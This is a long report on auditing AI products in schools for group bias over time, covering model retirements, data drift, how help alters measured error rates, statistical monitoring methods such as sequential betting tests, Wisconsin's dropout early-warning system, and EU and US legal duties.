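Vendors that build on another company's model face a larger change when that company releases a new one, which happens often. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) counted four new Google models in seven weeks. Constantin's *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (2026) lists Argon on September 30, Carbon on November 10, Hydrogen on November 12 and Neon on November 18. Before that, Google had released four cheaper models in 106 days, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). OpenAI has kept a similar pace, releasing new general models on September 29, October 26 and November 17, according to endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*.

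School products change less often than model release dates suggest, because vendors can usually stay on an older model for a while. But vendors have a financial reason to switch. Artificial Analysis found that Neon matched Carbon's overall score at less than half the standard cost per task. Its results also suggest that settings matter almost as much as the choice of model. On one test of reading complex documents, Neon scored 33 percent at its "high" effort setting and 28 percent at the next setting up, a difference as large as the one between Neon and Carbon.

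Retirement dates are the better guide to how long a vendor can wait before changing models, since they force the change. OpenAI warns that a retired model no longer accepts requests, and Google Cloud's *Model versions* describes retired models as permanently deactivated. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 and promised to keep it only until October 16, 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 shuts down on December 11, 2026, according to a table quoted in *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. Both models were therefore guaranteed for about 16 months, so a vendor that adopted either at release could not count on it for two full school years.

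A vendor may also change models without deciding to. If its product requests a model by a general name, the supplier can put a different model behind that name. The developer who started the forum thread asked what would happen to the general name "gpt-5-mini" once OpenAI shut down the dated version behind it. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, Google announced "automatic routing" on December 1 for Argon, which was then two months old. This presumably means that requests for Argon will go to another model.

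An AI company may retire a model before schools have the results needed to test its replacement. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced on November 18, 2025 that it would shut down one version of GPT-4o on February 17, 2026. Another announcement, reposted in *Deprecation notice*, gave three to six months' notice for a set of older models, including several that process speech. For the reading product, a three-month notice period starting in mid-November would fall between the autumn flags and the spring reading test, so the vendor would have to switch models before it had any reference labels for that year's students. It could still run the new model on last year's exercises, for which the results are known.

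There is little reason to expect the gaps to stay the same when the model changes. Essay scorers from different generations have erred in opposite directions for Asian writers, and a single tutor's bias can depend on the model it runs on. Corrections for bias do not carry over reliably between models either. Deho and colleagues adjusted data on bank fraud to remove bias, then trained several kinds of much simpler model on it. One kind was the fairest, another disadvantaged the group that the adjustment was meant to protect, and a third favoured that group.

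### When help changes the outcome

The reading example has so far set aside the possibility that help works and makes a correct flag look like a false positive.

Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, worked out what this does to measures of fairness. Applied to the reading product, their starting point is:

Chance of failing the spring test = (1 − h) × chance of failing without help + h × chance of failing with help

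Here h is the chance that a student gets help. Once teachers start acting on the flags, h rises for flagged students. Successful use of the product therefore causes concept drift, because flagged students' chance of failing changes even if the students and their exercises are the same as before.

Suppose that in each group the product again catches 80 percent of struggling readers and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. Teachers help everyone it flags. The help gets half of the flagged struggling readers in group A over the pass mark, but only a quarter of those in group B, perhaps because the materials are written for fluent English readers.

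| Measured against spring results | Group A, no help | Group B, no help | Group A, with help | Group B, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 24 percent | 38 percent | 24 percent | 38 percent |
| False negative rate | 20 percent | 20 percent | 33 percent | 25 percent |
| False positive rate | 10 percent | 10 percent | 18 percent | 21 percent |
| Precision | 67 percent | 84 percent | 33 percent | 63 percent |

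The product flags the same children in both cases, so it still finds 80 percent of those who would have failed without help. But measured against the spring results, it now seems to miss a larger share of struggling readers in group A than in group B. The false negative rate in group A has gone up because the help kept 640 flagged children from failing, which removed them from the denominator. A vendor that tried to close this gap would direct more attention to group A, where the help already works better.

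Only the flag rates stay the same, because they are calculated without using outcomes. Mishler and Dalmasso prove this for a fixed population and show that error rates and precision will generally change.

Mishler and Dalmasso illustrate the problem with a simulation of loans, in which a loan multiplies an applicant's odds of becoming a homeowner by ten. One model's predictions were equally reliable for both groups at first. Lenders then approved more loans for members of the poorer group whom the model had predicted would not buy a home. More of these applicants bought homes, so the model's negative predictions became less accurate, but only for that group. The more the lenders changed their decisions, the wider the gap grew. The simulation shows that the effect is possible, but not how large it is in schools, because the researchers chose a change in lending that affected only one group.

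A harmful flag, the kind that worried Whitmer and Beiting in Wisconsin, can make a product look better. Suppose teachers gave easier work to the 120 children in group B who were flagged by mistake, and 60 of them then failed the spring test. Those 60 flags would count as correct, and the measured false positive rate would fall from 10 to about 5 percent.

Mishler and Dalmasso propose comparing predictions with what would have happened without the intervention. A model whose error rates are equal by that standard keeps them equal no matter how the school's decisions change. But nobody can observe how a child who got help would have done without it. Schools could find out by withholding help from some flagged children at random, but few parents would agree to that. A more acceptable substitute is to have a teacher assess the reading of a sample of flagged and unflagged children before any help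 begins. Mishler and Dalmasso's remedy also doesn't protect against a change in the mix of students, because it assumes that the students stay the same.

### Evidence from universities and colleges

There is little direct evidence that gaps in a model's performance between groups of students change over time, and the studies disagree about the cause. *When the Past != The Future* (Deho, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured drift in student data and found that unfairness rose in proportion to it. Covariate drift had a larger effect than target drift, and the researchers found no guarantee that a model would stay fair.

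*Is it Still Fair?*, which shares several authors with that study, came to a different conclusion about proportion. It used records from two compulsory science and technology courses at an Australian university between 2015 and 2020, with 1,427 and 1,246 students. The researchers trained models on the earliest years to predict from students' activity on the course website who would pass, then tested them on later years and compared students by citizenship. The results for one model in the larger course were:

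| | Last years before the pandemic | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra drift in the disadvantaged group's data (scale of 0 to 1) | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Gap in overall error rate | 6 points against the disadvantaged group | 7 points in its favour |
| Gap in equalized odds | 7 points | 5 points |

The disadvantaged group's data drifted more in 2020, but one gap changed direction and the other shrank. In the smaller course, a model designed to be fair had the largest gap in predicted pass rates in both earlier periods and the smallest in 2020. None of the seven methods for making models fairer worked consistently over time and across all the study's datasets. Large drift in the most important data tended to come with larger gaps, but a vendor could not have calculated the gap from the amount of drift.

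Some of these reversals may be due to chance. Each period had perhaps 500 students. If half of them were in each group and the error rate was about 20 percent, the margin of error for a gap would be about 7 points, as large as the gaps found. The researchers trained each model 200 times on resampled data, but that does not remove chance variation in the students used for testing. The last period was also 2020, when the pandemic changed how students studied.

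In *When the Past Misleads*, Yao, Tang and colleagues (2025) used far more data. They took records of 1.3 million students who entered 23 community colleges in one southern American state between 2010 and 2021, and predicted who would return for a second year. For each college, they trained models on increasing numbers of past years, tested every model on the 2021 entrants, and compared AUC across four groups defined by sex and by whether students belonged to an underrepresented racial minority.

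The AUC gap between groups was wider where the relationship between data and outcomes had changed more for one group than for another. When the groups differed by an extra 0.1 on the measure of this change, the AUC gap was about 0.06 wider. The gap was not significantly related to differences in how much the groups' data had changed. No group was consistently worse off across colleges, so a vendor could not have known in advance which group to watch.

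Their simulation suggests how this happens. When the link changed for only one of two groups, the model became worse at ranking that group as the training data went further back, and slightly better at ranking the other. When only one group's mix of data changed, the gap between the groups stayed flat. This doesn't necessarily contradict the example of the recent arrivals, which concerns the error rate at one threshold, whereas the simulation measured AUC. The choice of measure may also explain part of the disagreement with Deho, Liu and colleagues about covariate drift.

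A school wants to know whether a product that was fair in 2015 was still fair in 2021, which requires keeping the product fixed and varying the test year. Yao and colleagues instead varied the age of the training data and kept the test year fixed. *Is it Still Fair?* kept the model fixed and varied the test year, but with small numbers. All of these studies concern adults and fairly simple prediction models, and none followed a product on sale to schools. For essay scorers and AI tutors, the main argument for repeated testing is how much results differ between models and prompts.

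Research outside education has also found that a model's fairness can change over time. Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh (2022), in *FEAMOE*, found this for several models on American mortgage data. Deho and colleagues cite a study by Castelnovo and others in which three models built to be fair no longer gave equal rates of positive decisions one year later, after the financial data of some groups had drifted.

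### Objections, and what a test before release can do

A model that performs equally well across groups sometimes continues to do so in a new setting. *Is it Still Fair?* cites work by Gardner and others, who moved prediction models from one institution to another and found almost no loss of fairness. A change in the mix of students also wouldn't affect the fairness of a product that worked equally well for every kind of student within each group. But a vendor can find out whether its product is that robust only by testing it in more than one place or year. This is a reason to run fewer tests after several good results, but not to skip the early ones.

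The objection to the premise that conditions change is stronger, because some districts hardly change. At one of the colleges that Yao and colleagues describe in detail, accuracy stayed about the same however many years of old data they added. If a vendor keeps the model, prompt and threshold fixed, and the district's enrolment and curriculum are stable, one full test every few years may be enough, and monthly tests would mostly produce false alarms. The district should still check its enrolment figures each year, which takes little effort, and infrequent testing is no longer enough once the vendor retires the model.

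A large enough problem does show up in overall accuracy. In the made-up district, though, chance alone can move accuracy by about 0.9 points from one year to the next, so the half-point fall caused by the recent arrivals would go unnoticed. If group B made up half of the district instead of a fifth, the same rise in its false positive rate would cut accuracy by 1.2 points, and an attentive vendor might investigate. Tracking overall accuracy therefore protects large groups better than small ones, when a bias test should do the opposite.

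For some changes, including the main example in this section, data from before release can reveal the new gap. A vendor that had measured the 20 and 8 percent rates separately before release, and had the district's enrolment forecast, could have calculated the 14 percent in advance. It could also have calculated the effect of a new threshold by working out the error rates again from stored scores. It could not have calculated how many children would start using a writing assistant, how well the extra lessons would work in each group, or how a model that did not yet exist would behave.

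Testing before release can also stop a bad product before any student uses it, which no later test can do. Testers can include kinds of students who are rare in any one district, and can run the same essay through the product under different names without affecting a real child's grade. Later tests need these results as a baseline. A district that finds a 4-point gap in the third year can tell whether the gap is new only if somebody measured it at the beginning, in the same way and for the same groups.

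## How to test repeatedly during use

A vendor can test a product in use by combining four kinds of test. It needs several because the most direct evidence of bias arrives late, and until then the vendor has to rely on indirect evidence.

| Test | When | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set | Before every change of model, prompt or threshold | Changes in the product | Changes in the students or their work |
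| Blind rescoring of live work | Every month | Errors on current work, including work by new kinds of students | Rare errors, and bias that the raters share |
| Monitoring of outputs | Every week | Broken data and sudden shifts | Changes in what the same work means |
| Full review | When results arrive | Gaps in error rates and calibration | Problems that needed fixing sooner |

### Rerunning a fixed test set

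The vendor stores student work from each group, with reference labels, and runs it through every new version before students use that version. For the reading product, this test set could be last year's exercises and spring results. For a tutor, it would be paired prompts.

Testing each version on the same student work makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose the set includes 600 students in group B who do not need help. The current version wrongly flags 60 of them and the new version 78, a rise from 10 to 13 percent. In two separate samples of 600, chance alone would produce a difference that large about 10 percent of the time. But the vendor can compare the two versions student by student. If both versions flag the same 48 students, then 12 are flagged only by the current version and 30 only by the new one. Chance would split those 42 students that unevenly less than 1 percent of the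 time. The vendor should then check whether group A's rate rose as much.

A bias test is worth rerunning even when only the wording of the prompt changes. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compared language models given a short scoring instruction with models given the full scoring guide. With the short instruction, one version of Llama 3.1 scored American students' essays an average of 0.39 points too low on a six-point scale. The full guide reduced that error to 0.05 points. On a separate collection of essays by English learners, the full guide increased the same model's average underscoring from 0.66 to 0.83 points on a five-point scale. The two collections used different kinds of scoring, so these figures do not measure a gap between groups. They do show that a vendor could change a prompt in a way that improves scoring on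 one set of essays and worsens it on another without noticing.

The vendor should also test the unchanged version twice to learn how much results vary by chance. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) found that a bias-correction tool gave different results in otherwise identical runs because one of its random settings was not fixed. Regular tests are useful even when the vendor has changed nothing, since its supplier may have switched the underlying model.

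A fixed set of test exercises cannot show that students have changed. If struggling readers in group B start using a writing assistant, last year's exercises will give the same reassuring result even if the model now works less well for those students.

### Test sets that go stale and judges that change

A test set becomes less useful as assignments and students change, and it can fail suddenly if a supplier trains a model on it. UPchieve's *Investigating Racial Bias in AI-Powered Math Assessments* gives a possible example from 2024. UPchieve, a non-profit that offers free online tutoring by volunteers, had GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus complete prompts from a public set used to test for racial bias. The models wrote slightly more positively for prompts about African Americans than for those about European Americans. An earlier test of an older model had found the opposite, and UPchieve reproduced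 that result with GPT-2. UPchieve thought it plausible that the suppliers had trained the newer models on the test data. The newer models may instead have been less biased, but testers can't tell which explanation is right from a public test set.

A vendor should keep its test set private and have its supplier agree in writing not to train on it. It can replace perhaps a fifth of the set each year and run the same version of the product on both the old student work and the new work that replaces it. If the false positive rate for group B is 10 percent on the old work and 12 percent on the new, the 2-point difference comes from the change in material, and the vendor should not report it as a change in the product.

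AI judges need the same care. Suppose a vendor uses a language model to judge whether an AI tutor's replies are helpful, and it approves 80 percent of replies to each group of students. The model's supplier then retires it, and the replacement model approves 78 percent for group A and 70 percent for group B. If the vendor also changed the tutor that month, it cannot tell which change caused the new gap.

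To prevent this, the vendor can fix the judge's version and prompt, and keep a few hundred replies that people have already rated. Before every test, it can rerun the judge on those replies and compare its agreement with the human ratings in each group. When it has to replace the judge, it should have both judges rate the same stored replies, then rescore the earlier results with the new one. It should also recheck the judge before using it for a different task. EduFair-Bench found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b agreed well with people when rating tutoring, but Kucia and colleagues found that it scored English learners' essays about 1.5 points too low.

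### Rescoring a sample of live work

Each month, the vendor or district draws a random sample of current work and has people judge it without seeing the product's output or the student's group. Raters can rescore essays. For the reading product, a teacher can give each sampled student a short reading assessment. The sample has to include students the product did not flag, or nobody will find the struggling readers it missed.

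The vendor needs to sample small groups at a higher rate than others, then weight the results by each group's actual share of students. Suppose it samples 200 students in group B who don't need help, half of them recent arrivals, and finds that the product wrongly flagged 20 of the 100 recent arrivals and 8 of the 100 others. The simple average is 14 percent. But if recent arrivals make up only a sixth of the students in group B who don't need help, the correct rate is 1/6 × 20 + 5/6 × 8, or 10 percent.

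Of the four tests, only this one can measure errors on current work within weeks. It also takes the most time. At ten minutes per student, 400 assessments take 67 hours. If a detector wrongly flags 0.5 percent of honest students, a sample of 200 will usually contain about one false accusation, which is too few to show whether that rate differs between groups.

### Watching outputs before the results arrive

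The student outcomes needed to check a model's predictions can take years to arrive. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) reports that the state's 2020–21 dropout model for eighth-graders was trained on students who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16, the most recent students whose graduation results were known. A full check of that model's predictions would not have been possible until 2025, by which time four newer models would normally have replaced it.

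If a school uses results as they come in, the early ones will include too many dropouts, because a student who drops out in tenth grade has a label at once, while one who stays has none until graduation. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that can set a time limit between a prediction and its outcome, which makes it possible to compare only students whose waiting period is over. Group data can also be late. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (2025) points this out about race, and a school may need weeks to decide whether a new student is an English learner.

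A vendor testing a model that predicts dropout can use an earlier result, such as whether a student passes ninth-grade courses, instead of waiting three more years to see who drops out. But failing a course may predict dropping out better in one group than in another.

Outputs are available immediately. Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson (2022), in *FairCanary*, compare the predictions for two groups without needing any outcomes:

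1. Rank each group's predictions from lowest to highest.
2. Divide each ranking into equal slices, such as tenths.
3. In each slice, subtract one group's average prediction from the other's.
4. Raise an alert if the difference passes a limit set in advance.

They tested this on invented data about 20,000 job seekers a day, using a model that predicted salaries. On the second day, they introduced a bug that recorded a lower degree for every woman who had a postgraduate one. The average difference between women and men went from about $156 in women's favour to $8,677 against them. An explanation tool correctly identified education as the cause. The $8,677 figure looks too large, because under the study's settings the bug should have cost a fifth of women $20,000 each, an average of $4,000 across all women.

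The method suits sudden faults like this one, but it is a much less reliable measure of bias, as four possible situations for the reading product show.

| Situation | Average score, A | Average score, B | Difference | Has the product become less fair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 20 percent | 40 percent | 20 points | |
| More children in group B fall behind, and the product detects it | 20 percent | 50 percent | 30 points | No |
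| A bug deletes some of group B's answers | 20 percent | 50 percent | 30 points | Yes |
| The pass mark rises, and half of group B now needs help | 20 percent | 40 percent | 20 points | Yes |

The second and third situations look identical in the outputs, and the fourth looks as if nothing has happened. So a vendor should treat a change in the difference as a reason to have people check some students, not as proof of bias or fairness. Ghosh and colleagues recommend using their measure alongside others that require outcome data.

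The optional automatic repair would be harmful here. It gives each student in the disadvantaged group the score of the student with the same rank in the other group. In group B, this would cut the share of students flagged from 38 to 24 percent, although 40 percent need help.

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) measured the same weakness on about 590,000 card transactions. Monitoring without outcomes detected every simulated change that affected the transactions' recorded features. It missed changes where those features stayed the same but different transactions were fraudulent. The paper also describes software that estimates a model's accuracy from the model's own probabilities. If a model flags 100 students with an average probability of 70 percent, the software estimates that 70 of the flags are correct. This works only while the probabilities are calibrated,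 so the estimate tends to be too optimistic when the link between students' work and their results has changed.

### The full review

When the spring results arrive, the vendor calculates both error rates, precision and calibration for every group, and applies the equivalence test with the margin agreed in advance. These results are the most direct evidence the vendor will get, but some students will have none. Suppose 200 of group B's 800 struggling readers move away before the spring test. If the product missed 40 percent of those who left and 20 percent of those who stayed, its true false negative rate is 25 percent, but the vendor will calculate 20 percent. The vendor should report how many students in each group have no result, and use the monthly samples to check whether those students differ from the rest.

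The review also needs a record of which students got help, because successful help makes correct flags look wrong.

### UPchieve's tests before launch

Besides its test with public prompts, UPchieve tested an AI system meant to estimate students' maths skills from tutoring conversations. It compared the system's estimates with scores on a standardised maths test taken within a week of the conversation. The students had reported their race in an earlier trial. This is a good design because the reference label, the test score, did not come from the people or the model judging the conversation.

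But only 66 sessions met the criteria, and judging by the published test statistics, the main comparisons used about 46 of them, across five racial categories. UPchieve found no statistically significant difference, though the average difference between real and estimated scores was roughly 7 percent lower for Hispanic students than for White students, and roughly 15 percent lower for students who were both Black and Hispanic. With an average of about nine sessions per category, chance could have produced these differences or hidden larger ones. UPchieve acknowledged the low statistical power and suggested an equivalence test for future work.

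The models tended to believe students who said they were bad at maths, which could lower the estimates for students from cultures that value modesty. Reading the models' explanations revealed this problem, which the averages could not. UPchieve also tried to create paired tests by having the models rewrite conversations in African American English and Mexican Spanglish, but gave up because the rewrites were stereotyped or in ordinary Spanish.

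UPchieve then launched the feature with several precautions, such as a scoring guide and a second model to look for bias. Its main questions moved "from equity to impact", and it said that how best to track bias during use was an open question. It planned to ask students for their background and their later test scores. This information would make a full review possible, although students who volunteer it may differ from those who don't.

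### Why weekly tests cause false alarms

A vendor that tests often will eventually find a gap that doesn't exist. Suppose the district now gives its reading test in rotation over a 36-week school year, so that results arrive every week for students who do not need help, about 33 in group B and 178 in group A. The vendor tests each week's results for a difference in false positive rates, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each time. If the rates are equal, the chance of at least one false alarm during the year is 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84 percent.

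Each weekly test is also likely to miss a real difference. With 33 students in group B, the margin of error for the group's rate is about 10 points, and a single test would detect a difference between 15 and 10 percent only about one time in six.

Testing all the data collected so far is better than testing each week's data alone, because the sample grows each week. These tests share data, but the chance of at least one false alarm during the year is still roughly 30 percent.

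### Spending the error allowance across looks

The simplest remedy is to test less often and divide the 5 percent chance of a false alarm among the tests. A vendor could hold four reviews a year, each using all the data collected so far, and reserve most of that 5 percent for the later reviews, when it has data on more students.

| Review | Group B students so far | Chance of a false alarm allowed | Gap needed to raise an alarm |
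|---|---|---|---|
| Week 9 | 300 | 0.5 percent | 5.3 points |
| Week 18 | 600 | 1 percent | 3.4 points |
| Week 27 | 900 | 1.5 percent | 2.7 points |
| Week 36 | 1,200 | 2 percent | 2.2 points |

The allowances add up to 5 percent, so the chance of any false alarm during the year cannot exceed that. Repeated testing is only slightly less sensitive than a single test at the end of the year. The single test would need a gap of 1.8 points instead of 2.2 to raise an alarm, but it could not have raised one in the autumn.

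The vendor has to set a schedule in advance for dividing the allowance among the looks. One rule that Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) tested in *Auditing Fairness by Betting* halves the allowance each time, from 2.5 percent at the first look to 1.25 percent at the second. The tenth look gets only about 0.005 percent, so a gap that opens late in the year is very hard to detect.

### A test that is valid at any time

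Chugg and colleagues recommend a different kind of test, which allows a vendor to look after every student and stop whenever it likes. They imagine a sceptic who bets that a model treats two groups differently. If the sceptic gets rich, the model is probably unfair. A simplified version for the reading product tests whether it wrongly flags group B more often:

1. Start with an imaginary stake of 1.
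2. Choose the size of the next bet, λ, using only earlier results. Here it stays at 0.3.
3. Take the next student in group B who does not need help, and the five or so such students in group A whose results have arrived since the last bet.
4. Multiply the stake by 1 + λ × (B − A). B is 1 if the product flagged the group B student and 0 if it did not, and A is the share of the group A students it flagged.
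5. If the stake reaches 20, conclude that the rates differ. Otherwise, go on to the next student.

If group A's false-flag rate is 10 percent, a false flag in group B multiplies the stake by 1.27, and a correct decision multiplies it by 0.97. When group B's true rate is also 10 percent, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.27 + 0.9 × 0.97 = 1, so the sceptic neither gains nor loses on average. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that in a game like this, the chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting stake is at most 1 in 20. This limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, no matter how often the vendor checks the results. For a 1 percent limit, the stake would have to reach 100 times its starting value.

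The stake grows by 41 percent in a week when the product wrongly flags 5 of 33 students in group B, and shrinks by 18 percent in a week when it wrongly flags 3. Nine weeks in a row with 5 false flags each would take the stake past 20.

The vendor should place a separate bet for each group B student, even if the results arrive in weekly batches. If it made a single bet each week on the groups' averages, a steady gap of 5 points would increase the stake by only 1.5 percent a week, and the stake would take more than five school years to reach 20.

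In the full method, a formula adjusts λ between −0.5 and 0.5 as results come in, so the sceptic can bet in either direction and risks little when there is no sign of a gap. Chugg and colleagues compared this method with repeated ordinary tests on credit, census and health insurance data. The ordinary tests raised far too many false alarms without correction, and with the halving rule they were usually slower than betting to detect real unfairness. The betting test stayed within its false alarm limit even when the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one partway through.

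The test can still miss a temporary gap. It is certain to detect a gap eventually only if the gap lasts, and a long fair period can leave the sceptic with a small stake when a gap begins. Starting again with a new stake each school year reduces this problem but adds a new 5 percent chance of a false alarm every year.

Most districts will want to know whether a gap exceeds the agreed margin. Chugg and colleagues test for this by splitting the stake between two bets, one for each direction, and subtracting the margin from the difference each time. The test flags a gap once either half of the stake has grown 40-fold. With a 3-point margin and 33 group B students a week, a 10-point gap would typically take six or seven weeks to detect, but a 5-point gap would take about two school years because only the 2 points beyond the margin count. The vendor therefore has to pool data across districts to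 detect moderate gaps early.

A low stake is not evidence of equal performance either. To show equal performance, a vendor needs a confidence interval that stays valid however often the vendor checks the results, and must wait until the whole interval lies within the margin. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes monitors whose error limits hold at all times simultaneously from those whose limits hold only at any single time. Anyone who checks a dashboard each week and acts on the worst result needs the first kind. Similar methods exist for calibration, and *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) develops one for monthly loan data.

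A cumulative sum (CUSUM) may be enough for weekly outputs, where an alarm only leads to a closer look. Narla's version adds up how far the gap in flag rates exceeds 11 points at each check and raises an alarm when the total passes 10. A gap that stays at 13 points adds 2 each time and triggers the alarm at the sixth check. Narla tried this only on a simulated shift, so a vendor would have to set its own limits. *KAISEN* judges such monitors by how long they usually run before a false alarm and how quickly they react to a real change, and a vendor should report both.

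### What to do after an alarm

The vendor should first check whether the gap also appears among students whose data did not trigger the alarm. If the gap could cause serious harm, such as false accusations of cheating, the vendor should suspend automatic use while it checks. For the reading product, teachers could reassess a larger sample of group B in the meantime.

Comparing the four tests helps locate the cause. If the result on the fixed test set changes, the product has changed. If that result stays the same but the live sample shows a gap, the cause is more likely to be the students, their work or how the school uses the product. The vendor can then break the errors down by version, date, school and type of student.

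The correction depends on the cause. A bug has to be fixed, while a bad prompt can be restored to its earlier wording. Kucia and colleagues suggest measuring a scorer's average error on a small set of human-scored essays and subtracting it from the scorer's results. This corrects the average error but may not close a gap between groups. If a scorer is 0.3 points too harsh on group A and 0.8 points too harsh on group B, adding the district average of 0.4 points to every essay's score leaves a half-point gap between the groups.

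Corrections can also widen the gap between groups. Narla tested a common correction, setting a separate threshold for each group, on models that predict outcomes such as reoffending, loan defaults and students' grades. It narrowed the gap in flag rates in 9 of 14 cases where the gap was large, but widened it in 3 of 4 cases where the groups were already almost equal. A vendor should therefore rerun the whole fixed test set for every group after a correction.

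If no correction works quickly, the vendor can return to the last version that passed. This works only if the supplier still offers the old model, so the vendor should always keep a tested alternative. Withdrawing the product is the last step, and it does some harm, because struggling readers in both groups would no longer be flagged. Withdrawal is easier to justify for a text detector, because a school can stop using its verdicts.

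Districts need to hear about a confirmed gap even if the vendor has already fixed it. They need to know which groups and dates it affected, how large it was and which students might have received a wrong result, so that they can reconsider earlier decisions. The contract should name who decides and set a deadline for each step.

### Wisconsin's early warning system

Without such deadlines, schools can keep seeing a system's scores long after an analysis finds a problem. In 2021, an internal analysis found that Wisconsin's dropout system raised false alarms about Black and Hispanic students more often than about White students, as Todd Feathers reported in The Markup in April 2023. Schools could still see the scores until October 12, 2023.

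Perdomo and colleagues studied about 215,000 students and found a different gap. The system scored each student's chance of graduating on time, and the scores were generally too low, especially for White students. Among students with an actual 80 percent chance of graduating, White students had a score of about 35 and non-White students about 60. A school that started with the lowest scores would have helped these White students first.

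Both findings can be true. More non-White students were at risk, so more of them fell below the threshold of 78.5, including many who went on to graduate. Yet at any given score, non-White students were less likely to graduate than White students. Lowering their scores to correct the ranking would have caused more false alarms about them. Retraining the models each year could not settle which error mattered more, so the state had to decide.

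The choice depended on whether flagging students helped them, which nobody knew. Perdomo and colleagues compared students just above and just below the cut-off and estimated that a "high risk" label raised the chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of −2 to 12. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response to the scores. García Mathewson (2023) reports in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* that some students found the labels stigmatising.

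Perdomo and colleagues calculated that choosing students by the characteristics of their schools and districts would have directed help at least as well as labeling individual students. Five schools accounted for 10 percent of the state's dropouts.

The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction told districts in a letter that it was pausing the system to explore tools that met schools' current needs, and advised them to use local data. The letter did not mention the racial gaps, so a district that relied on it would not have known which students' earlier labels to reconsider. The scores were still unavailable in August 2026.

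## Who has to test: law, purchasing rules and the dispute over comparing groups

A vendor that can run all of these tests may not be required to. The European Union's AI Act will require vendors of many education products to look for bias, but not until December 2027. In the United States, no general federal rule requires it, and Colorado has repealed the state law that came closest to doing so. An American vendor's duty to test therefore usually depends on its contract with the school district.

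### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Four uses in education count as high-risk:

- deciding who gets into a school or course, or which one they go to
- evaluating what students have learned, including when the result steers what they learn next
- assessing what level of education a student should receive or can access
- monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests

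An essay scorer clearly belongs on this list. The made-up reading product probably does too, as does a tutor that measures what students know and picks their next task. A tutor that only explains things is harder to classify, and software that only writes captions is not on the list. The fourth use covers cheating during tests, so the rules may not cover an AI-text detector used on homework, although a false accusation does the same harm there.

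A listed system can still avoid the high-risk label if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow preparatory task. That exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, and a product that predicts each child's reading results almost certainly does so.

Three articles contain most of what the provider (here, the vendor) has to do about bias.

| Article | What the vendor must do | What the Act does not specify |
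|---|---|---|
| 10 | Use data that represent the people the system is for, examine them for bias likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce it | Which groups to compare, and how small a gap must be |
| 15 | Reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, keep it up throughout the product's life, and state it in the instructions | What level is appropriate, and which measure to use |
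| 72 | Collect and analyse data on performance after sale, and check that the product still meets the requirements | How often to test, and with how many students |

Article 13 adds that the instructions must describe performance for specific groups "when appropriate".

The Act sets no numerical limit on how much a product's performance may differ between groups. Suppose the reading product misses 10 percent of struggling readers in group A and 25 percent in group B. The vendor has to look for such a gap and do something about it, but the Act doesn't specify whether 15 points is too much or whether cutting the gap to 8 is enough. It also doesn't specify whether error rates or precision should be equal across groups, and the product cannot achieve both. European technical standards are supposed to fill in some of this detail, but they are late.

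That lateness is one reason these duties were delayed. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the date for high-risk education systems to 2 December 2027. The European Union also blamed slow progress in setting up national authorities and procedures for checking compliance. Article 4a, which permits the use of sensitive data for bias testing, already applies so that vendors can prepare. Products on sale before the new date are generally covered only once their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities have a separate, later deadline.

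Vendors of education products check their own compliance, and no outside body has to approve the result. They must repeat the check after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that affects compliance and that they did not plan for in the first check. A new underlying model could easily qualify, but a vendor might argue that it had planned for model changes from the start.

Schools have smaller duties. They must monitor the product in use and tell the vendor about risks, and public schools must also assess its effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The 2026 regulation states that the organisations using a system can cause bias themselves, yet Article 10 binds only the vendor. If a school picks a threshold that widens the gap, the vendor will find out only if it gets data from the school.

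Other EU law strengthens these duties. The ban on racial discrimination in education covers indirect discrimination, where a neutral practice puts one ethnic group at a particular disadvantage without good justification, so even an unintended gap can be illegal in the EU. The US federal government has recently moved away from this approach.

### The end of disparate-impact enforcement

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any programme that takes federal money. For decades, the Education Department's rules under Title VI also covered disparate impact, where a policy that looks neutral disproportionately harms one group. If the department's Office for Civil Rights found such an effect, the school had to show that the policy was necessary and that no less discriminatory alternative existed, according to *Department of Education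 ends disparate impact enforcement under Title VI* (2026), an alert from the law firm Nixon Peabody.

The U.S. Department of Education's *Rescinding Portions of the Department of Education Title VI Regulations* (2026) removed those provisions, effective July 24, 2026. The office will now pursue only intentional discrimination. Families cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI themselves, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private parties have no right to do so.

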